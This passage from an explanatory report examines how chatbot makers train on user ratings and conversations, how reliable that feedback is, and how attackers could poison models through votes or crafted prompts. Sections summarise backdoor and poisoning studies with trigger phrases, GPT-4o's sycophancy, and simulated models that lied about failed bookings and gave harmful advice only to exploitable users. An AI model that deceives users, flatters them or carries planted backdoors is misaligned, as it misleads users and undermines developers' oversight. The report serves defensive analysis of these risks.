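They then trained the chat model by having it write four answers to each prompt and learn from the best-scoring one. A round of training took one to two days on 256 high-end processors. In the live test, each version of the model answered at least a million prompts. The lower weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 percent, and the higher weight raised it by 28 percent. Hearts are so rare that the 28 percent rise amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

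The side effects were easier to see. The helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with the lower weight and 16 percent with the higher one, and the safety score fell too. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 and 2.8 percent, respectively, because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

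Han and colleagues also found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It would therefore offer little protection against an attacker who gave hearts to pleasant-sounding false answers, so the separate reward for helpfulness would have to provide that protection. They showed that hearts can change the behaviour of a large commercial chatbot, but not that Meta retrains on them continuously.

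### Learning from what users write

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, searched WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, for users' written comments on the answers. About 27 percent of user messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25 percent expressed praise. Corrections could therefore provide far more training data than praise.

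They tested two ways of using these conversations. In the first, a language model rewrites the disappointing answer using the user's reply, and DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, which also works when the user gave no feedback, a model writes 64 answers to the user's request, and a reward model picks the best and worst based on a summary of that user's past preferences. Ten human judges preferred the trained models to the original Llama model in 72.6 percent of comparisons for the first method and 74.0 percent for the second.

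Much of the benefit depended on discarding bad examples. On a test that simulated users' judgements, the first method improved the model by 23.4 percentage points with filtering but by only 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to harmful comments, low-quality prompts and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests.

Jin and colleagues used a fixed dataset rather than a live product. They had replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones written by Llama, so users' comments were used to correct answers those users had never seen. They propose a loop in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, but they did not build one. Such a loop would give an attacker more control than a rating button does, because the text of the complaint would shape the preferred answer. One of their filters discards a rewritten answer if the reward model scores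 it below the original, but a plausible false claim might well score higher.

### What chatbot companies may train on

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* gives the late-2026 rules for its consumer plans. Data sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and users can turn it off without losing their chat history. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, which it may keep for up to 30 days. Its help pages on training give no retention period for the data it does train on. OpenAI may train on the Daybreak sessions of people in its Trusted Access programmes for sensitive work, such as cybersecurity, even if they have turned data sharing off.

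By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business products or from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Organisations can choose to share feedback and other data.

Anthropic changed its rules in autumn 2025 so that it could train on consumers' chats and coding sessions. Anthropic says that users choose to allow this. *Anthropic to train AI models on user chat transcripts unless opt-out* (2025) summarises a report by *The Verge*, which describes it as training unless users opt out, with new users choosing at sign-up and existing users in a pop-up. The two descriptions differ mainly in emphasis, since users see the choice but have to refuse it to opt out.

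If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep their conversations for up to five years with the user's identity removed. This applies only to chats that the user starts or resumes after turning the setting on. Deleted chats leave the company's storage systems within 30 days. Turning the setting off stops future use of stored chats. It does not remove them from finished models or from training already under way, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

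The change does not apply to Anthropic's commercial services, and by default the company does not train on business customers' conversations. But if a customer's employee presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic may train on that conversation. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the buttons.

Google's main control for Gemini is a setting called Keep Activity. In an automated assessment from June 2026, Terms.Law found that Google saves consumer chats and uses them to improve its models by default. According to Google's privacy notice, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, turning the setting off stops Google from training on future chats unless the user sends feedback. Notebookcheck reports that Google still keeps conversations for 72 hours with the setting off. Google can keep chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

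The best evidence on Meta comes from its researchers' papers, which describe using conversations from live products in both the chat-character project and the hearts experiment. Unlike a privacy policy, these papers do not set out what choices users have or how long Meta keeps their data.

At both OpenAI and Google, feedback overrides a user's opt-out. Opt-outs therefore reduce the number of ordinary conversations available for training, but they don't keep out an attacker, who can get around the opt-out by pressing the rating button.

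| Product | Signal | Delay | Who can contribute | Known checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5–2 hours | Users with Privacy Mode off | No release test described |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to the agent's work | About 5 hours | Users with Privacy Mode off | CursorBench, other tests, monitoring |
| Taobao query suggestions | Clicks | One day | Shoppers on the homepage | A/B test of daily updates |
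| Tencent CodeBuddy | Code that the programmer ends up with | No fixed cycle described | Tencent Cloud developers | Filters for errors, passwords and malicious code |
| Meta chat characters | Conversations, annotators' rankings, some user reactions | About a month | Users of the characters | Data filters, safety review, A/B tests |
| Meta AI hearts experiment | Heart reactions | 1–2 days of training | Meta AI users | Helpfulness and safety rewards, A/B test |
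| ChatGPT | Conversations and ratings | Not stated | Consumers who have not opted out, and those who rate answers | Tests before release |
| Claude | Conversations and ratings | Not stated | Consumers who allow training, and business users who rate answers | None described in the data policies |
| Gemini | Conversations and feedback | Not stated | Users with Keep Activity on, and those who send feedback | Human review of some chats |

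### Where disclosure stops

A company with permission to train on a conversation may use it for something other than preference tuning, such as teaching a model facts or writing styles, building a test, or training a separate classifier to detect harmful requests. Anthropic says it collects consumer chats partly to improve its detection of harmful content, and it lists research and the study of user behaviour among its uses for ratings. A thumbs-up might therefore never be used to train Claude itself.

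OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, but it does not explain how it selects conversations, how much weight it gives a rating, or how long a rating takes to affect a released model. Nor does it state in its current help pages whether newer models learn from ratings as the April 2025 version of ChatGPT did.

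## How reliable is user feedback when nobody is attacking?

To spot false ratings, a developer needs to know how often honest ones are wrong. Some of the best public figures come from BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter research chatbot that Meta put on a website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta planned to train on the chatbot's conversations in large batches (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*).

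### How people rated BlenderBot 3

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. By this measure, 60,128 conversations, or 26 percent, were adversarial, and they put the share of adversarial participants at around 30 percent. They admit the threshold is fairly arbitrary. The measure also groups people who were merely rude with people who were trying to trick the bot.

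The share of hostile conversations also depended on publicity. A small advertising trial before the launch attracted far fewer of them. After the launch and the press coverage, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. A developer therefore can't assume that hostility will stay at the same level from one month to the next.

Although 31 percent of users rated something, only about 4 percent of the bot's messages received a rating, split roughly evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Users who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason. To check these ratings, Xu and colleagues showed samples of the messages to crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks). Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided whether it was good.

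| What the user did | Messages that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up added little information, since most unrated messages were good. Thumbs-downs were more informative but much more disputed. Crowdworkers considered about 49 percent of the disliked messages good, weighted by how often users chose each reason for disliking a message.

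Users weren't necessarily wrong half the time, because crowdworkers reading a log may not know what the user wanted. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how hard it is to judge conversation. But a developer who hires people to check ratings will see the same disagreement, whether the users or the checkers are right.

Hostile users also gave much honest feedback. Crowdworkers agreed with "off topic" and "nonsensical" complaints slightly more often in adversarial conversations than in ordinary ones. Thumbs-ups were less reliable in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers approved of 80.9 percent of the liked messages, compared with 91.7 percent elsewhere. Discarding all feedback from hostile users would therefore remove useful complaints along with the less reliable praise.

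### Training BlenderBot 3x

Meta then used this data to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. It first built a reward model that classified messages as good or bad. Trained only on users' ratings, the model correctly classified 80.7 percent of test messages. The test included only messages that three crowdworkers had judged unanimously. Removing users whose ratings contradicted the model's predictions too often, a kind of filter Meta had developed alongside its earlier SafetyMix benchmark, raised accuracy to 82.0 percent. Training on crowdworkers' judgements instead gave 88.8 percent, with only a quarter as many ratings, though this comparison favours the crowdworkers because they also labelled the test messages. Combining both sources gave the highest accuracy, 89.2 percent.

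The reward model could now label the messages that nobody had rated. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to imitate the good messages and used a method called the Cringe loss on the bad ones. For each small piece of text in a bad message, this method picks another piece to which the model gives a high probability and shifts probability towards it. They then had the improved chatbot write new answers, labelled those with the reward model, and trained again, for three rounds in total.

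Crowdworkers compared answers to 213 conversations, all with safe contexts, and judged 94.4 percent of BlenderBot 3x's answers good, up from 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers' judgements had also shaped the reward model, so some of this gain may come from learning their particular tastes. Members of the public also rated the new version higher, giving a thumbs-up to 3.47 percent of its messages, compared with 2.12 percent for BlenderBot 3, but that test covered only 957 conversations.

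An experiment with a smaller version of the chatbot helps explain why this worked. Training directly on users' ratings gave no clear benefit, and the chatbot's answers moved further from reference answers written by members of the lab. Training a reward model on the same ratings, and using it to label many more messages, gave a clear improvement. A reward model picks up what many ratings have in common, so individual mistakes matter less, but it also picks up mistakes that many users share.

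### What users praise and complain about

Users also write feedback in the chat itself. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched for such feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare anonymous models. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users thanking models for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get past the model's safety training and used praise as encouragement.

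In WildChat, however, praise also tended to follow well-written, demanding requests, so its meaning depends on who is using the product. Liu and colleagues found that simply training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones can make it worse. Using the content of complaints helped on short, human-written test questions, but not on longer and more complex ones.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that earlier researchers undervalued user complaints because they used language models to judge the results. In the study, two models revised answers that users had complained about in real conversations, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89 percent of the time with the complaint and 70 percent without it, and the smaller model 53 and 26 percent. In cases where only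 the revision made with the complaint had worked, a judge model preferred that revision just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one.

These figures are uncertain because Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured success with an automatic check that agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations. But complaints also helped both models on artificial errors, where the check was much more reliable, so written complaints probably contain information that a model can't infer on its own.

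Much of the information in user feedback applies only to the person who gave it. Someone may ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan, but that doesn't make the recipe a bad answer for everyone else. A model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used as a filter classified only 47.9 percent of complaints as ones that should apply to all users who asked the same thing. Training a shared model on the rest would teach it some people's personal preferences.

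### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, it discovered how much damage a preference shared by many users can do. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The new version of the model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

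OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that the new reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

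The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a likely cause. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not describe any test that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

The pre-release tests missed the sycophancy for reasons that also matter for poisoning. The offline results looked good because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The small A/B test also looked good, but its measures included the same thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs that OpenAI had just added as a reward. If users like flattery, a model that this training has made sycophantic will score well on such a test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

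OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. Neither account mentions users trying to manipulate the model.

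### Why training makes a shared bias stronger

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude contain a similar bias. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by agreeing that the user was being persecuted or by writing all of the user's messages to a romantic partner. These conversations had a higher than average share of thumbs-ups. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, probably because many already regretted what they had done.

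Sharma and colleagues can't show that users gave a thumbs-up because of the distortion, since each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to select answers changed the frequency of harmful deference little. So a bias in users' ratings need not carry over fully to the final model, at least if the developer also trains on other signals.

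Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Suppose a user states something false, and the model agrees with probability $p$ and corrects the user otherwise. If training pushes gently towards higher reward, the change in the probability of agreeing is approximately

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big).$$

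Here $\eta$ measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards for agreeing answers and for correcting ones. If agreeing answers get higher rewards on average, training makes them more common, and a small increase in $\eta$ makes them more common still. For example, with $p = 0.3$, a reward gap of 0.5 and $\eta = 0.2$, the model would agree 2.1 percentage points more often. Under stronger training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate, so the averages no longer determine whether agreement becomes more common.

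The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost never agrees with the false claim, so training has very little to amplify. An attacker who can only rate the model's own answers faces the same limit.

### Models that exploit a few users

A bias that only a few users share can still change a model if the model can distinguish them from other users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, then repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and retrained the model on them with KTO.

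In one set of conversations, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say it had made the booking. In another set, people told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting those urges. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them.

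Williams and colleagues then tested a more realistic mix of therapy users, in which most rewarded sensible advice and only a small group rewarded encouragement. Even when that group was 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise its members from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. Ratings from the other 98 percent did not prevent this, because they taught the model how to treat users like the ones who gave them.

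Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. When only 2 percent of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, although here it came from ordinary training and not from an attacker.

The researchers tried to prevent this, with limited success. Making safety examples up to 75 percent of the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch. Cursor's coding agent found similar loopholes in its reward while working with real programmers.

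This study shows what training on such feedback can do to a model, but not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues invented the users' reactions, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They found the same pattern in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

### When people say thank you for a failure

Users also give misleading feedback out of politeness, or because they can't see that something went wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied both in 127 simulated "lives" of small language models. In each life, a model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The lives lasted from 14 days to a year, apart from a six-day pilot.

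Most of them took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A model that learned only from attempts that had really succeeded raised its score from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then tried a separate model that judged from the user's reaction whether the attempt had succeeded. One version mistook polite goodbyes for praise, for example when a customer who was leaving with nothing said "thanks for trying". Three of its five lives collapsed after the first night, having learned from one to three of these failures.

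The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It wrongly counted 1.0 percent of polite complaints and goodbyes as successes, down from 15.8 percent. Four of its five lives did nearly as well as the ideal for two weeks, then declined until day 60, although very few of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp does not know why, but these models were learning from only about two attempts a day.

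Reading feedback more accurately couldn't help when users didn't know the outcome. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test, the customer never sees the database the agent changes, so customers sincerely thanked agents that had charged the wrong card or left the job unfinished. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the lessons it accepted came from failed attempts. After training on those lessons, the larger of the two models solved 4 percent of the test tasks, down from 23 percent. Some of that drop had other causes, since the same model fell to 13 percent when it learned only from real successes.

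Across 97 of the two-week WebShop lives, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score (−1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score). This overstates how much the failures lowered the scores, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. Excluding the lives that learned only from real successes weakens the correlation to −0.61.

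The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 lives that relied on users' reactions, seven learned from at least one failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. None of the other 13 ended that low. These models had at most six lessons that night, so one bad lesson could be a large part of their training. A chatbot with millions of users would dilute a bad lesson much more, but a model that adapts to one person or a small company might not.

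### Which errors average out

Accidental clicks and careless ratings mostly cancel out. Suppose 80 percent of users would approve of one answer and 50 percent of another, but a fifth of all clicks land on the wrong button. The measured approval rates would be 68 and 50 percent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the better answer still scores higher, and more ratings make the developer more certain that it is better. BlenderBot 3x improved even though its users' ratings were this noisy or worse.

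Personal preferences only partly average out. If some people want short answers and others want long ones, training on everyone's ratings will favour whatever the majority wants. That may be fine for style, but the majority's preference doesn't show which answer is factually correct.

More ratings don't help when many users make the same mistake. If users generally prefer flattery, thank a model for breaking its rules, or can't see that a booking failed, a million ratings will still mislead the developer. These errors are systematic, and so are an attacker's ratings, which all push the model the same way. When honest users already favour that direction, the attacker's ratings look like ordinary feedback. Someone who wants a laxer model can praise it for answering improper requests, as some of the LMSYS users did. Someone promoting a false claim can reward a confident, pleasant answer that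 other people might have liked anyway.

The BlenderBot 3 figures give a rough idea of how well honest users' mistakes would hide an attack. If attackers supplied 1 percent of all thumbs-downs and always used them on good answers, a developer could catch them all by flagging every thumbs-down that crowdworkers disagreed with. But the attackers' ratings would make up only about 2 percent of those flagged. If the attackers instead supplied 1 percent of all thumbs-ups, always on bad answers, they would account for about 9 percent of the flagged thumbs-ups, because honest users praise bad answers less often than they criticise good ones.

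A developer can't identify an attacker just by finding ratings that seem wrong. Unusual ratings are more suspicious when many new accounts give the same one, or when they concern one narrow subject and arrive within a few hours of each other. Even that isn't proof, because a small group of honest users who share an unusual taste could produce a similar pattern.

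## Can one user change a model with votes alone?

Votes alone can change which of two answers a small language model prefers, and a few hundred can be enough. The main evidence is *LLM Hypnosis*, a study by Hillel and colleagues at MIT, first posted in July 2025 and later revised. There is much less evidence that one person could get a commercial chatbot to tell everyone a false story. The models in the study often picked a false statement when choosing between two, but they seldom produced an invented fact when answering an open question.

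### Why the answer has to vary

A user can't write the model's answers, but Hillel and colleagues found a way to use votes to teach a model something it doesn't already do. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model give the answer the attacker wants about half the time and a harmless answer the other half. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up whenever the wanted answer appears, and can also give a thumbs-down to the harmless one. If the developer trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to give the wanted answer to that prompt. The attacker hopes the change will carry over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

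For this to work, the attacker's prompt should resemble the questions that other people will ask. It should also produce the wanted answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time. A model with only two possible answers shows why. Let $s$ be the model's score for the wanted answer minus its score for the other one. The probability of the wanted answer is then

$$p = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

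A thumbs-up trains the model to raise $\log p$. It pushes the score $s$ with strength $1-p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $s$. The attacker can reward the wanted answer only when it appears, which happens in a fraction $p$ of attempts, so the average push per attempt is $p(1-p)$. This is also the slope of $p$ with respect to $s$. The average push is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller.

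| Chance of the wanted answer | Thumbs-ups from 100 attempts | Push from each | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the attacker orders the model to repeat a sentence, the model nearly always does so, and rewarding that answer with a thumbs-up changes the model very little. If the wanted answer is very rare, each thumbs-up has a strong effect, but the attacker has to wait a long time for a chance to give one. Reinforcing rare answers is still possible, especially for someone who can automate the attempts.

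At the start of training, KTO, the method used in most of these experiments, multiplies all of these pushes by the same constant, so the comparison still holds. The same factor, $p(1-p)$, also limits how fast training can amplify flattery. However, the calculation covers only the attacker's own prompt, so it takes an experiment to show whether the model's answers to other people's questions change too.

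### Choosing between two statements

Hillel and colleagues mostly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, which is about the same size. They usually trained on 2,000 records, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and stood in for the votes of honest users.

In the first test, the researchers tried to teach the model about made-up animals, such as the "wag", supposedly found in the jungles of Africa. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a planted statement about the animal than to a harmless one. It did so in 5 percent of questions before training and 51 percent after. The figure rose to 65 percent when the attacker's prompts also included the ordinary question that other users would ask, which fits the idea that the attacker's prompts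 should resemble those of other users.

For comparison, Hillel and colleagues simulated an insider who could write false answers directly into the training data. The resulting model preferred the planted statements on 97 percent of questions. Limiting the attacker to prompts and votes weakened the attack, but it still had a considerable effect.

They then tested false headlines about real subjects: Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the Federal Reserve and American unemployment. The model's preference for the false headlines rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The starting figure is high because, as Hillel and colleagues point out, a model this small is weak and often makes things up. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at around 60 percent throughout, so a developer who checked only a general benchmark would have missed the change.

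In the last test, the attacker rewarded insecure code. The task was to write a program that connects to a financial website, and the insecure version skipped the check that the website is genuine, so someone intercepting the connection could read or change the data. Before this training, the model preferred the insecure code at most 3 percent of the time. Afterward, it preferred the insecure code in 53 percent of multiple-choice questions, and 60 percent of its open-ended answers contained insecure code.

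The code attack needed much more poisoned data, however. The multiple-choice result came from 5,000 training records, of which 40 percent, or 2,000, were poisoned. The first version of the paper nevertheless concludes that a few hundred poisoned records are enough to produce insecure code.

### Answering an open question

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. In their revised paper, Hillel and colleagues therefore also asked the models open questions, such as what a wag is, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer contained the invented facts planted in the attack. These facts rarely appeared. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 records were poisoned, only 16 percent of answers contained them. The models mostly gave the answers they would have given before the attack.

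The multiple-choice test checks only whether the model gives the planted sentence a higher probability than the harmless alternative, while the open-question test measures how often the model writes it. Suppose a model gives the planted sentence a probability of one in a thousand and the harmless alternative one in two thousand. The multiple-choice test counts this as a success for the attacker, because the planted sentence is twice as likely. But someone who asks an open question would see that sentence only about once in a thousand answers, because the model could write many other things instead.

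Some of the multiple-choice gains may also reflect familiarity with the test sentences. The test appears to have reused planted statements from the training data, and a model tends to assign a higher probability to sentences it has trained on. The attacker would still have changed the model, but this is a weaker result than teaching it a fact it can express in different words.

Hillel and colleagues also changed the training settings for the open-ended test. To keep the model from collapsing, they used a fifth of the earlier learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and three passes through the data instead of one. So the models that did so well at choosing between statements were not the ones that answered open questions. If the original, stronger settings damaged a model's writing, TinyMMLU might not detect it, since it is also a multiple-choice test.

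Insecure code is the important exception, because it appeared often in open-ended answers. This is probably because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, and training only had to make the insecure version more likely. To describe a wag, it had to learn something new and then bring it up without a reminder. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the chatbot also already knew how to say goodbye, and the hearts made it do so more often. Votes may be better at changing a model's habits than at teaching it facts. One coding task is too little evidence to establish this, but if it is true, coding assistants are more at risk from this attack than chatbots that answer factual questions.

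### Weaker results with DPO

Hillel and colleagues repeated the basic experiments with DPO, keeping the model, the data and the share of poisoned records the same. The effects were much smaller, at 11 and 5 percent.

A more recent experiment also found that DPO teaches a preference more easily than a behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on a dataset in which an attacker had poisoned 10 percent of the pairs to make the models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. After training, the models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. The attacker could write both answers in a pair, so the limits of voting don't explain the weak result.

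*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* offers a possible but unproven explanation based on DPO's loss. Training can reduce this loss just by making the rejected answer rarer, so the attacker's answer may stay rare too.

### Do the paper's claims follow?

In the abstract of the revised version, Hillel and colleagues claim that a single user without special access can cause "persistent, system-wide changes" in a model. They also claim that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method, and that preference tuning can make lasting changes to what a model knows.

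The experiments do support the narrower claim that an attacker doesn't need to write the model's answers. This matters for developers who assumed that votes could affect only tone or style. However, the experiments simulated the voting with software that assembled the training records and attached a fixed label to each, so nobody had to collect the answers through a chat window.

Whether a single user could do this depends on the product. One determined person could cast 200 votes in a little over three hours, at one vote a minute. But those 200 votes made up a tenth of all the training data. In a dataset of a million rated answers, such as the one Meta built from hearts, a tenth would be 100,000. The claim therefore relies on a small number of votes still working when they are a tiny share of the total.

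The simulated honest users' feedback also gave the developer unusually little help. None of it concerned the attacker's subject, and Zephyr had little left to learn from it because the model had already trained on UltraFeedback. A lack of honest feedback on the subject is realistic for an animal that nobody else has heard of, but much less so for Apple or the Federal Reserve, which many honest users would ask about. Some of them would presumably give a false headline a thumbs-down, and none of the tests included such votes.

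The change is persistent in the sense that it outlasts the conversation, but the experiments tested each model after one round of training. A commercial model may go through many more, and the results don't show whether a planted belief would survive them.

The claim about training methods is the weakest. The attack has small effects under DPO, so it is not completely specific to KTO, but the choice of method seems to matter a lot. The claim about knowledge has a similar problem. If a model prefers a statement in a test but almost never generates it, the model has learned only part of what the attacker wanted.

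Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few false claims and one kind of insecure code, on small models, and that companies may already filter out such attacks. These limits appear in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, which is probably why people often cite the study as proof that one user can reprogram a chatbot.

### Crafted prompts without any votes

An attacker may not need to vote if the developer, like Meta, trains on new answers to users' prompts and uses software to score the answers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who supplies only the prompts.

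The attacker wanted the model to produce more toxic text whenever a certain word appeared, such as a politician's name, and to behave normally otherwise. This required prompts that led to toxic answers which the scoring software wrongly rated highly. Reinforcement learning would then train the model to give more answers like these.

Chen and colleagues found such prompts in two ways. In the first, they ran existing prompts through GPT-2, a small public model, and kept those whose answers scored high on both toxicity and reward. In the second, they put a suitable toxic sentence in the prompt itself and used an optimisation program to find extra text that made the model repeat it. Neither method required access to the target model's parameters or scoring software, because public substitutes were good enough.

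They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and on smaller public replicas of GPT-3. In the most-cited results, crafted prompts made up 1 percent of the training prompts, or about 40 out of 4,000. According to the abstract, toxicity became up to two times higher when the trigger word was present. In the detailed results for Llama 2, the average toxicity score with optimised prompts was more than three times as high with the trigger (0.254) as without it (0.078). Prompts that the attacker had selected but not optimised increased toxicity by only 26.5 percent at the same 1 percent share.

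Chen and colleagues found the largest increase in toxicity when they used the smallest share of optimised prompts. With larger shares, the trigger had less effect, in one case raising toxicity by only 36.2 percent. If the attack worked as intended, a larger share should have worked at least as well. The exact size of the effect is therefore doubtful, even if the effect itself is real.

The scoring software was also probably easier to fool than a commercial developer's would be. Chen and colleagues used public classifiers that detect hate speech, toxic comments or positive sentiment, and used their output as the reward. Such a classifier can miss an unusually phrased insult, and nothing else in the training would penalise the answer. Meta's hearts experiment, by contrast, combined separate rewards for user reactions, helpfulness and safety.

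Chen and colleagues estimated that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1 percent of the training prompts. They based this on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, which they say had an average of 37.56 prompts per user and a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. Supplying 1 percent of a million prompts would take about 266 average users, or fewer if each sent more. Their conclusion that compromise is "potentially inevitable" wherever developers train on users' prompts goes well beyond their tests on a handful of small models. But the study shows that removing the thumbs-up button would not prevent every attack.

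### Does the number or the share of poisoned records matter?

A large product's size protects it if an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, but not if the attacker needs only a fixed number of records. In the second case, one person might be able to supply enough.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text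 as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues then did something similar in post-training. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service for customising models, to answer in German after a trigger phrase. To succeed more than 80 percent of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. They also trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

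$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of records and $b$ is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned records in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so these figures are only a rough guide to how little the number of poisoned records needed depends on the size of the dataset.

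A trigger phrase is a particularly favourable case for the attacker because it appears nowhere in the clean data, so adding more clean records doesn't train the model how to respond to it. The attacker in these experiments also wrote each poisoned example in full, including the answer, which a voter can't do.

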